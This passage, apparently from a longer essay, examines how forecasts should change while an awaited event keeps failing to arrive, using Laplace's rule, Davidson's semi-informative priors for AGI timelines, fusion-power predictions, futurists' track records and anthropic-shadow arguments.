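The median date moves back by half a year for every empty year. After year 15, arrival within the window is less likely than not, so the forecaster can no longer name a median date inside it. With each empty year, she should become more alert but less confident that anything is coming. The geneticist Raphael Falk had both reactions while waiting for a call that a dean had said he might make between ten and eleven. By half past ten, Falk thought the call was becoming less likely, but he was also more nervous about starting a procedure that it would interrupt.

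Most people find this hard to work out. Falk and colleagues gave 61 American students two problems, one about a letter with an 80% chance of being in an eight-drawer desk and one about a late bus with a 60% chance of still running. Each student judged long-term hope in one problem and short-term hope in the other. Thirty-five students correctly said that long-term hope falls as the search or wait continues, and 27 that short-term hope rises, but only twelve got both right. None of the students who had to give numbers got a full set correct.

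About two thirds of the answers held one of the probabilities fixed. One student wrote that the chance of the letter being in the desk was 80%, "and that's it!" In the twenty-year example, someone who reasons this way would, after ten empty years, still give an 80% chance of arrival by the deadline and an 8% chance of arrival in the next year. Others fixed the chance per drawer and subtracted it for each empty drawer, which in the same example would give 40% by the deadline and 4% in the next year. The correct figures, 67% and 6.7%, lie in between, so people can lose confidence in a deadline too slowly or too quickly.

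Students did better when Falk and colleagues showed them a drawing of a desk with ten drawers, two of them locked. A third of one group of 54 answered correctly, and in a later group of 109, 44% got the long-term question right and 67% the short-term one. None of these students then solved the bus problem, although the arithmetic was the same. People who follow forecasts of new technology have no such drawing, and probably do no better.

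The chance for the next year rises only because each failure rules something out. Falk and colleagues contrast this with a drunk man who can't remember which keys he has tried. If a searcher picks one of the twenty openable drawers at random each year and forgets the result, then after ten failures the chance that the letter is in one of them falls from 80% to about 71%, and the chance of finding it on the next attempt from 4% to 3.5%. A research field that eliminates bad approaches resembles the methodical search, but if it repeats its mistakes, it is closer to the drunk man's search, and its failures give no reason to expect success sooner.

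### An unknown rate

In most cases nobody knows the hazard rate. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed treating every possible rate between 0 and 100% as equally likely at the start. Averaged over all those rates, the chance of *n* empty years is 1/(*n* + 1), so after *n* empty years the chance of at least *k* more is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + *k* + 1). *On the Foundations of Universal Sequence Prediction* derives this formula for a run of identical observations. The chance is one half when *k* is *n* + 1, so the median further wait is *n* + 1 years. The chance that the event arrives in the next year is 1/(*n* + 2).

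Laplace's rule, applied to AI research since 1956, gives a median arrival date of 1977 when calculated in 1966, after ten years without arrival. The median is 2017 when calculated in 1986 and 2097 when calculated in 2026. It moves two years later for every year that passes without arrival, because each such year makes high annual probabilities of arrival less believable. Someone who always said "twenty years" would have given a later date than Laplace's rule until about 1975 and an earlier one since.

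The rule assigns implausibly high probabilities to early success. Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022) points out that it would have given the scientists at Dartmouth a 50% chance of success within the first year and a 91% chance within ten years. If they had counted days instead of years, it would have given them a 50% chance on the first day. After several decades, the choice between days and years hardly affects the median, but the implausible starting probability still distorts the result. Seventy years of failure make a field look much more hopeless if it was given a fair chance of immediate success than if it was expected to take centuries.

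### Davidson's semi-informative priors

Tom Davidson tried to remedy this in *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines*, a 2021 report for the grant-making organization Open Philanthropy. He asked what someone should believe about AGI if she had gone into isolation in 1956 and had since learned only that AGI had not arrived and how much effort went into AI each year. By AGI he meant programs that can do virtually any mental task as well as any human, at no greater cost. Given that AGI had not arrived by 2020, Laplace's rule gives a 20% chance that it will arrive by 2036. Davidson thought this too high, mainly because the rule gives AGI a 50% chance of arriving in the first year.

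His method requires four choices:

- The first-trial probability is the chance of success on the first attempt.
- The number of virtual successes sets how fast failures lower the estimate. If the first-trial probability is 1/100, a hundred failures reduce it to 1/200 with one virtual success but only to 1/110 with ten.
- The start-time is when failures begin to count, usually 1956.
- The trial definition says what counts as one attempt.

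With one virtual success and a first-trial probability of 1/*X*, the chance of success on the next trial after *n* failures is 1/(*X* + *n*), and the median further wait is *X* + *n* − 1 trials. Laplace's rule is the special case in which *X* is 2. Davidson used values of *X* from 100 to 1,000, with 300 as his central value. He based them on reference classes, which are groups of past cases comparable with AGI, such as ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field was trying to build and inventions that transformed work and society. Epoch AI adds a class of notable mathematical conjectures, based on how long they took to resolve. Few such projects succeed on the first attempt, so one of Davidson's approaches was to count how many had succeeded after a given number of years and work backwards to a first-year chance. He admits that the choice of *X* is a matter of judgement and that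 no other input affects the answer as much.

With an *X* of 300 and calendar years as trials, the chance of AGI between 2020 and 2036 is about 4%. The same formula gives about 5% for the first sixteen years of a new field. More than sixty years of failure therefore lower the chance by only about one percentage point, because someone who expected the work to take about three centuries has no reason to be surprised by them. Davidson concludes that the failure so far is not strong evidence against AGI by 2036. Within his framework, anyone who puts the chance well below 5% must have thought AGI extremely hard before research began.

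A calendar year may be a poor unit for counting attempts, since far more people work on AI now than in 1960. Davidson therefore also counted each 1% increase in total researcher-years, or in the largest amount of computing power used to develop an AI system, as one trial. A doubling contains about seventy such increases, so a year has about seventy trials if computing power doubles every year, but only ten if it doubles every seven years. Since both inputs were growing fast, these definitions put many trials in the years before 2036.

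| What counts as a trial | AGI by 2036, low first-trial probability | Central | High | High, counting from 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar year | 1% | 4% | 9% | 12% |
| 1% more researcher-years | 2% | 8% | 15% | 25% |
| 1% more computing power | 2% | 15% | 22% | 28% |

Davidson combined the three definitions, started with a 10% probability that AGI can't be built, and estimated an 8% chance of AGI by 2036 and a 20% chance by 2100. Other inputs he found plausible gave between 1% and 18% by 2036.

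*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) treats the method mainly as a check on forecasters who reason from the details of AI development, because they may share the same errors and base rates from other technologies come from outside that debate. The review also puts the method's central estimates between the 2030s and mid-century. This seems inconsistent with Davidson's own summary, which gives AGI only a 20% chance by 2100 and so implies a median date after 2100.

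Davidson's prior depends heavily on a number that nobody can observe, the chance that a first trial at building AGI would succeed. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* called the prior "useless" because nobody can say what the first trial was or how likely it was to succeed. That goes a little too far, since Davidson treats the trials as a convenient way to describe how long he would expect the work to take, and someone can hold such an expectation without believing that there was ever a first attempt. Epoch AI lists other weaknesses, including that the method ignores how close current systems are to AGI. In 2022 Epoch thought this made the near-term figures too high. By late 2026, when some company leaders were claiming that AGI had already arrived, the same omission could just as easily make them too low.

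### When the chance rises from year to year

Laplace's rule goes badly wrong when the hazard rate changes. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) repeats a well-known example about human life. Based only on years survived, the rule gives a ten-year-old an 11/12 chance of living another year and an 80-year-old man an 81/82 chance. The child is actually more likely to survive the year, because the risk of death is higher at 80 than at ten.

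An invention can behave in the same way if the effort or knowledge behind it keeps growing. Suppose the hazard rate starts at 0.5% a year and doubles every ten years. At the start, the median wait is about 34 years. After thirty years without the invention, the rate has reached 4% and the median wait has fallen to about 11 years. The median arrival date is now about seven years later than it was at the start. Someone who saw only that the date had slipped several times could easily miss that the remaining wait was now much shorter.

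| Empty years so far | Constant rate of 3.4% | Twenty-year window | Unknown rate (Laplace) | Rate doubling every ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 12.5 | 1 | 34 |
| 10 | 20 | 7.5 | 11 | 25 |
| 15 | 20 | 5 | 16 | 21 |
| 30 | 20 | Window closed | 31 | 11 |

*Median further wait, in years.*

The same thirty years without the event can therefore leave a median remaining wait of 11, 20 or 31 years. An observer can't tell which is right from the non-arrival alone, because her observations are the same in all three cases.

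This makes a rising rate a convenient excuse, because a forecaster who has missed several dates can always say that the chance is higher now than it was then. The claim needs independent support, such as growth in spending or computing power. Davidson's framework, which bases trials on researchers and computing power, is one way to make the claim explicit. Each failed trial slightly lowers the chance of success on the next one, but the chance per calendar year can still rise if the number of trials per year grows fast enough. A long wait can also count against the claim. In the example, the chance of fifty empty years is only about 11%, so a wait that long would be a reason to doubt that the rate rose as supposed.

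### Revisions a forecaster could have predicted

A coherent forecaster may know in advance that her median date will probably move. If she assumes a constant rate of arrival, she can be sure that her median will be a year later next year unless the event has happened by then. But she should not be able to predict whether her probability for a fixed year will rise or fall on average. If she gives a 50% chance of arrival by 2040 but expects to give 40% next year, averaging over everything that might happen, she should say 40% now.

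A sequence is a martingale if its expected next value always equals its present one. *Threshold Martingales and the Evolution of Forecasts* (2021) uses this property as the standard for judging how forecasts of a future quantity change as the date approaches. Departures from it indicate flaws in the forecasts, which analysts can then correct.

The average of a forecaster's possible future probabilities has to include the case where the event arrives. Suppose that in 2020 a forecaster thinks the event has a constant 3.4% chance of arriving each year, and therefore gives 50% to arrival by 2040. There is a 29% chance that the event arrives by 2030, which would raise her probability to 100%, and a 71% chance that it doesn't, which would lower her probability to 29%. Weighted by their chances, these outcomes average to her original 50%. But anyone who looks only at events that haven't arrived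 will see only the probabilities that fell, so even a perfect forecaster will appear to have lowered her probability year after year.

To judge a single forecaster, an observer can subtract the drop in probability that waiting alone would cause. If the forecaster gives a probability *p* to arrival by the deadline and *h* to arrival in the coming year, a year without arrival should by itself lower *p* to (*p* − *h*)/(1 − *h*). In the example, this is a fall from 50% to about 48%. If her probability falls to 43% instead, the other five points need an explanation, such as a failed experiment or a cut in funding. She should not be able to predict such news, and over time, news that raises her probability should balance it. A forecaster who cuts her probability by an extra five points every year is making a predictable error, because she could have learned from the earlier cuts that her starting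 figure was too high.

Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, used the martingale property to derive a different test. It rests on the idea that people who change their minds a great deal should, on average, also become more certain. Augenblick and Rabin measure uncertainty as *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the forecaster's probability for the event. This is largest at 50% and zero at 0% or 100%. They measure movement as the sum of the squared changes in *p*. For a rational forecaster with a correct starting probability, expected movement equals the expected fall in uncertainty. If she ends up certain that the event will or won't happen, her expected movement over the whole period equals her initial uncertainty.

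The forecast for 2040 shows how this works if she reports her probability in 2020, 2030 and 2040.

| Outcome | Chance | Her probabilities | Movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrives by 2030 | 29% | 50%, then 100% | 0.25 |
| Arrives between 2030 and 2040 | 21% | 50%, 29%, 100% | 0.54 |
| Has not arrived by 2040 | 50% | 50%, 29%, 0% | 0.13 |

The movements, weighted by their probabilities, average 0.25, which equals the initial uncertainty of 0.5 × 0.5. Much more movement than this over many forecasts suggests that a forecaster overreacts to news or forgets what she knew before. Much less suggests that she underreacts or clings to her first opinion.

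Augenblick and Rabin applied the test to 3,408 volunteers who had estimated the chances of 291 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014. On average, their estimates moved 20% more than the fall in uncertainty warranted. Volunteers who revised their estimates too much in the first half of a year also tended to do so in the second, which suggests a lasting habit.

The test is less useful for the steady slippage that people complain about in forecasts of new technology. A single forecast that changes wildly can be enough to show that a forecaster is updating irrationally. If she starts at 50%, rational updating has less than a 5% chance of producing total movement above 2.69. But a single forecast that changes smoothly can't show irrationality, however smooth it is. Augenblick and Rabin give the example of a politician who will win an election unless he makes a gaffe first, so his chances rise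 slightly each day he doesn't make one. When a technology fails to arrive before a deadline, the probability that it will arrive in time falls in the same gradual way, and a rational forecaster's probabilities could follow that pattern half the time.

They also say that other tests suit other errors. Their movement test detects a tendency to drift back towards 50%. If a forecaster always leans towards one outcome, a better test is whether the changes in her forecasts average zero over many questions. In one of their simulations, forecasters started at 60% when the correct figure was 50%, then updated correctly. With a hundred sequences of forecasts, the test of average changes detected the error 52% of the time and the movement test 6%, barely more than its false alarm rate. Someone who habitually names dates that are too early makes much the same mistake as these forecasters.

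*LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) applies the movement measure to AI agents, along with a test of whether the size of a belief predicts its next change, and warns that both can attribute overreaction to a rational agent. The tests also need probabilities, which few forecasters of distant events publish. Augenblick and Rabin prove that if a person reports only an expected value and nobody knows how widely the outcomes could range, any sequence of revisions could be likely for a rational person. Someone who publishes only an expected arrival date can therefore revise it almost however she likes without proving herself irrational.

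### Seventy years of fusion forecasts

Nuclear fusion has one of the longest series of dated forecasts of any technology. In August 1955 the Indian physicist Homi Bhabha told an international conference in Geneva that people would be generating useful electricity from fusion by 1975. Time's *The Atomic Future* reports that some scientists thought this highly optimistic, while Bhabha insisted he was being conservative. Lewis Strauss, who chaired the US Atomic Energy Commission, called fusion power a long-range project. According to Modern Power Systems, someone asked Bhabha at the next conference, about two years later, how long it would take now, and he answered "Twenty minus two." He was treating 1975 as a fixed date, whereas someone who thought fusion had the same chance of arriving each year until it came would have said twenty again. Amasa Bishop, who directed the American programme,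 was less definite. ITER's *When fusion was almost there* quotes him as hoping for a full-scale device "within the next decade or two", given hard work and some luck.

Later forecasts did put the reactor further off. In *Fusion power's future*, Turchi (2022) recalls from sixty years in the field that the reactor was said to be ten years away when the research programmes were ten years old, twenty years away after twenty years, and thirty after thirty. This almost exactly matches Laplace's rule, and Turchi says that the only time scale seems to be the time already elapsed. However, this is one physicist's memory of many briefings, and the published forecasts follow a different pattern.

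Takeda, Keeley and Managi (2023), in *How Many Years Away is Fusion Energy?*, collected 45 statements published between 1985 and 2022 and fitted curves to the waits they predicted. Their summary figures must refer to a first demonstration plant, since their curve for commercial plants showed much longer waits in the early 2000s. Adding each predicted wait to the year of the forecast gives the date it implied.

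| Time of forecast | Years away | Implied date |
|---|---|---|
| 1955 (Bhabha) | 20 | 1975 |
| About 1993 | 19.3 | 2012 |
| About 2003 | 28.3 | 2031 |
| About 2013 | 27.8 | 2041 |
| 2023 | 17.8 | 2041 |

Between 1955 and 2023 the implied date moved back by 66 years, very close to the 68 that a constant rate with a median wait of twenty years would produce. But it moved unevenly, slipping by about nineteen years between 1993 and 2003, almost as fast as under Laplace's rule, then by about ten in the next decade, and not at all after that. Takeda and colleagues conclude that the old joke about fusion always being thirty years away is now wrong, and that progress is accelerating.

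Their data support this only weakly. They counted quotations of the joke as forecasts, assuming that people who repeat it probably share the sentiment. About a dozen of the 45 statements are such quotations, including one from a book written to dispel the idea that fusion is always fifty years away. A straight line through the data shows the predicted wait shrinking by roughly 2.5 years per decade for one type of plant and 4.3 for the other, though the two figures are swapped between the paper's text and its table. Neither trend is statistically significant. Even if both are real, the predicted dates still slipped by about six or seven years per decade, because the wait for a fixed date would shrink by ten. The curved fits are significant and do show the recent improvement, but several of the newest entries are the aims of private companies and public programmes, so they are closer to targets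 than forecasts.

The constant rate fits people's forecasts about fusion much better than it fits what happened. If the median wait in 1955 had really been twenty years, the chance of no fusion power by 2025 would have been 9%, as calculated above. That could have happened by bad luck, but it is more likely that the early forecasters overestimated the rate. By Laplace's rule, someone counting from 1955 would now expect to wait until almost the end of this century, far beyond the 2041 date implied by recent forecasts.

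Supporters of fusion can reply that calendar years are the wrong thing to count. Carlos Romero Talamás, who runs a fusion company, argues in Gizmodo's *Why Is Fusion Energy Always ’10 Years Away’?* (May 2026) that the early optimism assumed adequate and steady funding, which governments never provided. Many researchers left the field for good when funding was low. If he is right, a poorly funded year was only a fraction of a trial in Davidson's sense, and seventy such years are weaker evidence about how hard fusion is than seventy well-funded years would have been. But he offers this explanation after the dates were missed, and his company needs funding.

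There is also evidence that the rate has risen. Tammy Ma of the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory told Gizmodo that its National Ignition Facility has achieved ignition ten times, and Romero Talamás counts more than fifty private fusion companies, most of them less than ten years old. But Arianna Gleason of the SLAC National Accelerator Laboratory notes that the facility's lasers fire one to three times a day, while a power plant of that type would need about ten shots a second. The chance of fusion electricity next year is therefore close to zero, well below the constant-rate model's 3.4%, even if the chance for some year in the 2040s is much higher. Turchi points out that people used to tell the same thirty-year joke about electric rocket propulsion, which hundreds of spacecraft now use. He thinks frequent, quick rounds of testing made that possible, and that fusion experiments may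 be too large and expensive to test that way.

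## The argument that such predictions have always failed

The joke about fusion relies on an argument that people use against many other predictions. At the DealBook Summit in late 2024, the venture capitalist Sarah Guo dismissed the fear that AI will destroy humanity by saying that people had once expected trains and electricity to end the world too. Spelled out, the argument has two premises and a conclusion:

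1. Past predictions that a world-changing event was about to happen have failed.
2. The prediction that AI is about to transform or destroy the world is of the same kind.
3. It will therefore probably fail as well.

This argument is reasonable if its premises hold. If someone drew 100 past predictions at random, found that all of them had failed, and could not tell the new one apart from them, Laplace's rule would give the new one a chance of about 1%. But people who make this argument rarely draw their examples at random, some of the examples did not clearly fail, and it is often unclear which past predictions the new one resembles.

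### How people choose the examples

The AI researcher Yann LeCun has compared fears about AI to old fears about coffee. The argument is that coffee turned out to be fine, so AI will be too.

Suppose a listener wonders whether 90% of past scares were groundless or only 50%. A speaker who looks for a groundless scare will find one in either case, so his example has a likelihood ratio of 1. If he picked a scare at random and it proved groundless, the ratio would be 0.9 ÷ 0.5, or 1.8. If he picked ten at random and all proved groundless, it would be about 357. How he found his examples therefore matters much more than how many he has. Coffee is also not a clear example of a groundless scare, because kings feared that coffeehouses would breed revolution, and people did organize in them before the revolutions of 1688 and 1789.

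On a more generous reading, the speaker only wants to remind the listener of false alarms she already knows about. But the listener also knows of dangers that people took too lightly, such as tobacco, leaded petrol and the painkiller OxyContin. The reminder helps only if false alarms are more common than neglected dangers, and nobody seems to have counted both. Counting them would be hard because someone would first have to decide what qualifies as an alarm.

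Some writers answer with a list of old fears that came true. Machines put textile workers out of work, books weakened the habit of memorizing long poems, and easier divorce led to more divorce. This list is just as selective. It includes the panic over Dungeons & Dragons, but a critic points out that the game did not lead children to Satanism, which is what people had feared. The same critic adds a failed prediction missing from the list, that gay marriage would lead to legal bestiality. The list also understates the old predictions, because many of the people who warned of these changes expected society to collapse, which did not happen. Nearly all the fears on the list are about moral or social decline, so even a complete record of them would be weak evidence about predictions that the world is about to end.

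### Whether people expected trains to end the world

One writer who worries about AI checked Guo's examples by searching online and questioning an AI model at length. The writer found no serious claim that trains would end the world, though Victorian doctors did suggest in medical journals that the speed and jolting of trains could drive passengers mad, and some by-laws required insane passengers to travel in a separate carriage. Electricity also caused justified alarm, because overhead wires in New York kept killing people, but the writer found no one who expected it to end the world.

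The closest match was the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva. In 2008 a man in Hawaii sued to stop it because he thought it would create a black hole that would swallow the Earth. Almost all physicists thought he was wrong. The writer concludes that in every case either laypeople feared the end of the world and experts reassured them, or hardly anyone feared it. AI is different because many experts share the fear.

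The same writer also asked on Twitter for specific predictions of AI catastrophe that had proved false, and received none that qualified. The lack of examples is weak evidence, since fewer than 10,000 people saw the request and many of them already agreed with the writer. The replies did include some embarrassing cases, such as a 2023 proposal for strict controls on any AI system trained with more than a certain amount of computing power. Publicly released systems had already passed that threshold without harm. The writer argues that a call for caution isn't a prediction, but accepts that if no AI capable of disempowering humanity has emerged within about ten years, it will be fair to say that people like them raised false alarms.

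Ben Landau-Taylor makes a stronger version of the argument in Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026). He agrees that nobody expected trains to end the world, and he finds no popular fear of a technological apocalypse during the Industrial Revolution. Some nineteenth-century intellectuals worried that coal would run out, but the public took little notice. He dates the change to the end of the First World War, when writers and politicians across the West began to say that the next war would destroy civilization. Since then the public has feared nuclear fallout, overpopulation, the exhaustion of raw materials, nuclear winter, global warming and now AI. By his account, people wait twenty or thirty years for each apocalypse and then lose interest, usually without anyone having refuted the prediction.

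This history is more useful than a remark about coffee because it describes a pattern and tries to explain it. But Landau-Taylor chose the fears on his list because they fit the pattern, and he does not also list warnings that people wrongly ignored.

### What counts as a failure

Several of the predictions on Landau-Taylor's list were partly right. In 1932 the British politician Stanley Baldwin told Parliament that air power would wipe out European civilization in the next war. In the Second World War, bombers burned London, Dresden and Tokyo, and about 7% of Europe's population died. Landau-Taylor says that this death toll was no worse, as a share of the population, than that of the Thirty Years' War in the seventeenth century, and that civilization survived. He is right that Baldwin's prediction was false as stated, but someone who ignored it on the grounds that prophets of doom are always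 wrong would have been much further from the truth.

Other predictions were conditional. Scientists who warned of nuclear winter said what would happen after a large nuclear war, and no such war has taken place. One can attack their models, as Landau-Taylor does, but civilization's survival doesn't count against their prediction.

A warning can also prevent what it warns about. Before the year 2000, programmers feared that computers which stored years as two digits would fail when the date changed to 2000. Governments and companies spent billions on repairs, and little went wrong. Sceptics argue that much of this work was probably unnecessary, because little went wrong even in countries that had spent hardly anything. But those countries often used software that Western companies had already repaired, or had too few computers to be at risk. This weakens the comparison, though it is still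 hard to tell how much harm the repairs prevented. Landau-Taylor himself says that industrial pollution stopped being a threat because wealthy countries made factories clean up in the 1970s, so the people who had called for the cleanup were wrong about the outcome partly because others acted.

Some predictions clearly failed. The biologist Paul Ehrlich opened *The Population Bomb* in 1968 by announcing that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s whatever anyone did. Because he had ruled out prevention, he could not later claim that his warning had worked. Luu's *futurist predictions* reports that Ehrlich later deferred the deadline by changing "1970s" to "1970s and 1980s", and eventually denied having made any predictions.

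### What reviews of long-range forecasts found

A fairer test would collect a forecaster's predictions before anyone knew which had come true, or at least collect all of them afterwards. Muehlhauser looked for reviews of this kind and commissioned one himself. He learned little from any of them. Besides the vague wording and missing probabilities described earlier, he found that:

- Some precise forecasts are hard to check. A 1980 forecast said that 400 cities would have more than a million people by 2000, but the sources he had gave no figures for that exact year.
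- Reviewers usually have nothing to compare the results with. A forecaster can get a high score by predicting only what everyone expects.
- Forecasters often had little reason to be accurate, because nobody planned to check. As far as he could tell, the people behind even the most famous long-range studies never went back to score them.

Tetlock's study of political experts avoids most of these problems, but the "long-term" results in his 2005 book are mostly for forecasts that looked three to five years ahead. When the book appeared, only a few of the ten-year forecasts and none of the 25-year ones had come due. Muehlhauser found that expert accuracy fell towards chance, and by less than he had expected, though people often cite the book as showing that it falls to the level of chance after five years. Tetlock and colleagues have since published results for some of the longer forecasts,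 the ones on nuclear weapons and borders described earlier.

In *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*, Karnofsky tried to get round the problem of selection by asking Arb Research, a small consultancy, to score the predictions of Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, the "Big Three" science fiction writers of the mid-twentieth century. They were famous for their stories rather than their predictions, so he could not be accused of picking them for their successes. Arb searched 475 files, about a third of the writers' non-fiction, and collected every prediction that it could find about technology and its effects. The scorers marked each one as right, wrong or ambiguous and rated how far it departed from what people expected at the time. The figures below cover predictions that looked at least thirty years ahead.

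| Writer | Right | Wrong | Ambiguous or near miss | Share right, leaving out the ambiguous | Share right, difficult predictions only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 48% |
| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 58% |
| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 6% |

In 1964 Asimov predicted that by 2014 only unmanned craft would have landed on Mars, though a manned expedition would be in preparation. He also predicted for 2014 that people would read documents on the screens of their phones and that vehicles would increasingly travel a foot or two above the ground. *Scoring the Big 3's predictive performance* (Leech 2022) gives Arb's verdict that the three writers it scored, including Asimov, were neither great nor terrible at prediction.

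Luu reached a much harsher conclusion about a different group, the people on Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists. He scored those whose predictions were old enough and clear enough to judge. Patrick Dixon was right 10% of the time, Ray Kurzweil 7% and Michio Kaku 3%. Several others had been too vague to score. Luu found better records among people with deep knowledge of one field, such as the programmer Steve Yegge, who was right 50% of the time, but he chose these people from memory and warns that this may have biased the comparison.

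Part of the gap comes from how strictly each reviewer scored. Luu complains that Arb counted statements that something "may well" happen as correct predictions, and that Karnofsky left out near misses instead of counting them as wrong. If every ambiguous case counted as wrong, Asimov would drop to 35%, Clarke to 40% and Heinlein to 28%. Those figures are still several times higher than Luu's for the futurists, so either the choice of people studied explains some of the difference, or Luu was stricter about much more than near misses.

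Kurzweil's record shows how far a scoring rule can change the result. Volunteers graded 105 predictions he made in 1999 about 2019, on a scale from 1 for true to 5 for false. Luu counts a prediction as true only if its average grade rounds to 1, and three of the 105 pass. A response, *dan luu on futurist predictions*, reanalyses the same grades. Six predictions pass if the median grade must be 1, and fourteen pass if the most common grade must be 1. Kurzweil's admirers credit him with 86% accuracy on a different list.

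Few of these figures are much evidence about timing. Most of the predictions in Arb's collection had no clear date, so the scorers gave them the average time span of the same writer's dated predictions. Only 25 were difficult, purely technological and clearly dated. Of these, eleven were right, seven wrong and seven ambiguous. According to a Scientific American article on Asimov's predictions, almost every new technology takes longer to arrive than science fiction writers imagine. Its example is large solar power stations in the desert, which were slow to come but are now being built. According to the response to Luu, if someone in 1960 predicted an unlikely event for 2010 and it happened in 2011, the prediction was false but a much better guide than one that had named 1965 for something that still hasn't happened.

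By any of these scores, it is false that technology forecasts have always failed, but the forecasters were often far too confident. Karnofsky cites a review of *The Year 2000*, a book of forecasts by Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener, that judged about 45% of them accurate. Muehlhauser reads the book as claiming 90 to 95% confidence. Karnofsky accepts that the forecasters were overconfident but thinks this is a separate question from whether such people can make interesting predictions with a fair chance of being right. He has a stake in the answer because he argues that advanced AI could make this the most important century in history, and Luu accuses him of repeatedly overstating the evidence in his own favour.

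### Nobody survives to record a success

If a prediction of human extinction came true, nobody would be left to record it. Anyone who counts such predictions will therefore always find that every one has failed, however high the risk was.

*Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (2007) applies this idea to natural disasters. The object whose impact helped kill off the dinosaurs about 65 million years ago was 10 to 20 kilometres across. Only impacts within a fairly narrow range of sizes could have led to the evolution of modern humans, so the past that humans can observe is not a random sample of possible histories. The paper uses a toy model to argue that survivors will tend to underestimate the risk of catastrophe.

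To illustrate the effect with invented numbers, suppose that intelligent life could evolve on 1,000 planets, that each has a 50% chance of a giant impact, and that nine in ten impacts end all life for good. Five hundred planets escape, 50 are hit but recover, and 450 lose all life. Observers can appear on the remaining 550 planets, and only 50 of those, or 9%, have an impact in their past. If observers everywhere took the rate they saw as the true risk, their average estimate would be 9%, when the true risk was 50%.

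One reply is to count smaller events that leave survivors. Objects from micrometeorites to bodies many kilometres across hit the Earth, so scientists can estimate how often the largest arrive from how often the others do. Historians can also count the times a nuclear war almost started. If a kind of disaster had often come close to wiping out humanity, there should be traces of near misses. There seem to be few for asteroids and volcanoes, which suggests that humanity has not merely been lucky to survive a very high risk from them. This check works less well for a new technology, which has had little time to produce near misses.

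Philosophers also dispute whether survivors should correct their estimates at all. In *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, Thomas (2024) argues against the claim that the historical record is biased in this way, and *Against Anthropic Shadow* gives a Bayesian argument for the same view. Comparing the planets above with another 1,000 where the chance of an impact is only 10% shows what is at issue.

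| | Risk of impact 50% | Risk of impact 10% |
|---|---|---|
| No impact, observers appear | 500 | 900 |
| Impact, observers still appear | 50 | 10 |
| Impact, no observers | 450 | 90 |

An observer who finds no impact in her past could be on any of 1,400 planets, 900 of which have the lower risk. If she began by thinking the two risks equally likely, she should now give the lower one a 64% chance. She would reach the same figure if she had never thought about her own survival, because the likelihood ratio is still 900 to 500, or 1.8. The average observer in the high-risk group underestimates the risk, but that is no reason for any one observer to adjust her estimate, since she doesn't know which group she is in.

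*Against Anthropic Shadow* supports this with an analogy about inhabitants of a planet who look at the colour of their sky. Those with a blue sky would, on average, misjudge how often catastrophes happen. But the colour gives them no information about the risk that isn't already in their historical record, so they should keep their original estimate.

A defender of the correction can say that the observer should take her own existence for granted and compare only planets with observers. Of these, 91% have no impact in their past if the risk is high and 99% if it is low. The ratio is then only 1.09, so a past without impacts gives her almost no evidence about the risk. If every impact were fatal, the ratio would be exactly 1. The disagreement is about whether her existence is itself evidence for the lower risk. In this example, counting it as evidence restores the ratio to 1.8.

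If Thomas is right, humanity's survival so far is evidence against a high risk of extinction. But it is the same evidence whether or not anyone made predictions, so a long list of failed predictions adds nothing to it. The dispute doesn't matter for most of the predictions on such lists, because famines, computer failures and the peaceful arrival of human-level AI would all leave people alive to record them. The absence of successful predictions of these events therefore needs some other explanation.

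### Which past predictions are of the same kind

A listener has to choose a reference class before using the record of past predictions to judge a new one, such as the claim that transformative AI will arrive by the end of 2036.

Someone reminded of religious groups whose dates passed might compare a prediction of imminent transformative AI with predictions that a new world is about to begin. None of those has come true, and 100 failures would suggest about a 1% chance that the next will. Someone who sees it as a technology forecast could look instead at Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein, who together got 44% of their clear predictions right. Davidson compared AGI with ambitious research projects and major inventions, and estimated an 8% chance of it by 2036. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 *Bio Anchors* report extrapolated the measured fall in the cost of computing to estimate when developers could afford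 as much as a brain-like system might need. Karnofsky's summary of that report gives a more than 10% chance of transformative AI by 2036.

These estimates, made without examining any AI system, range from 1% to 44%. The highest is surely too high, because it includes many predictions that were far less ambitious. Heinlein got just one of his 17 difficult predictions right, though Asimov and Clarke did no worse on theirs. The method behind the lowest estimate can't be trusted to rule out a first success, because it would have ruled out every previous one. Any new invention belongs to some class with no successes if one defines the class by what is new about the invention. Before 1903, for example, every attempt to fly a powered aeroplane had failed, so the class of "machines that will let people fly" had a success rate of zero.

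Advocates of the 1% figure can answer that the resemblance to prophecy is more than superficial. People have always been drawn to stories in which the world is about to be saved or destroyed, and this attraction could distort an argument about computers as easily as one about scripture. That is a good reason to give prophecies some weight. Suppose a listener gives equal weight to the prophecies, at 1%, and the science fiction writers, at 44%. Her estimate is about 22.5%. If a sceptic then shows her 900 more failed prophecies, the first figure drops to 0.1%, but her estimate falls only to about 22%, because she is still unsure whether prophecies are relevant.

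The accuracy of a forecast based on a measured trend depends heavily on what the forecaster infers from the trend. Muehlhauser quotes a 1980 forecast that the world would have 6.35 billion people in 2000, when the actual figure was about 6.1 billion. His 1972 example, that carbon dioxide would reach 380 parts per million by 2000, came true about five years late. Both forecasters simply extended the existing trend. In 2001 Kurzweil said that people were gaining almost half a year of life expectancy every year and would be gaining more than a year within ten years, so that life expectancy would in effect become unlimited. According to Luu, the real gain was 0.3 years a year worldwide and 0.2 in the United States, and the growth was slowing. By 2016, fifteen years after his original forecast, Kurzweil had postponed the date by eighteen years, to 2029.

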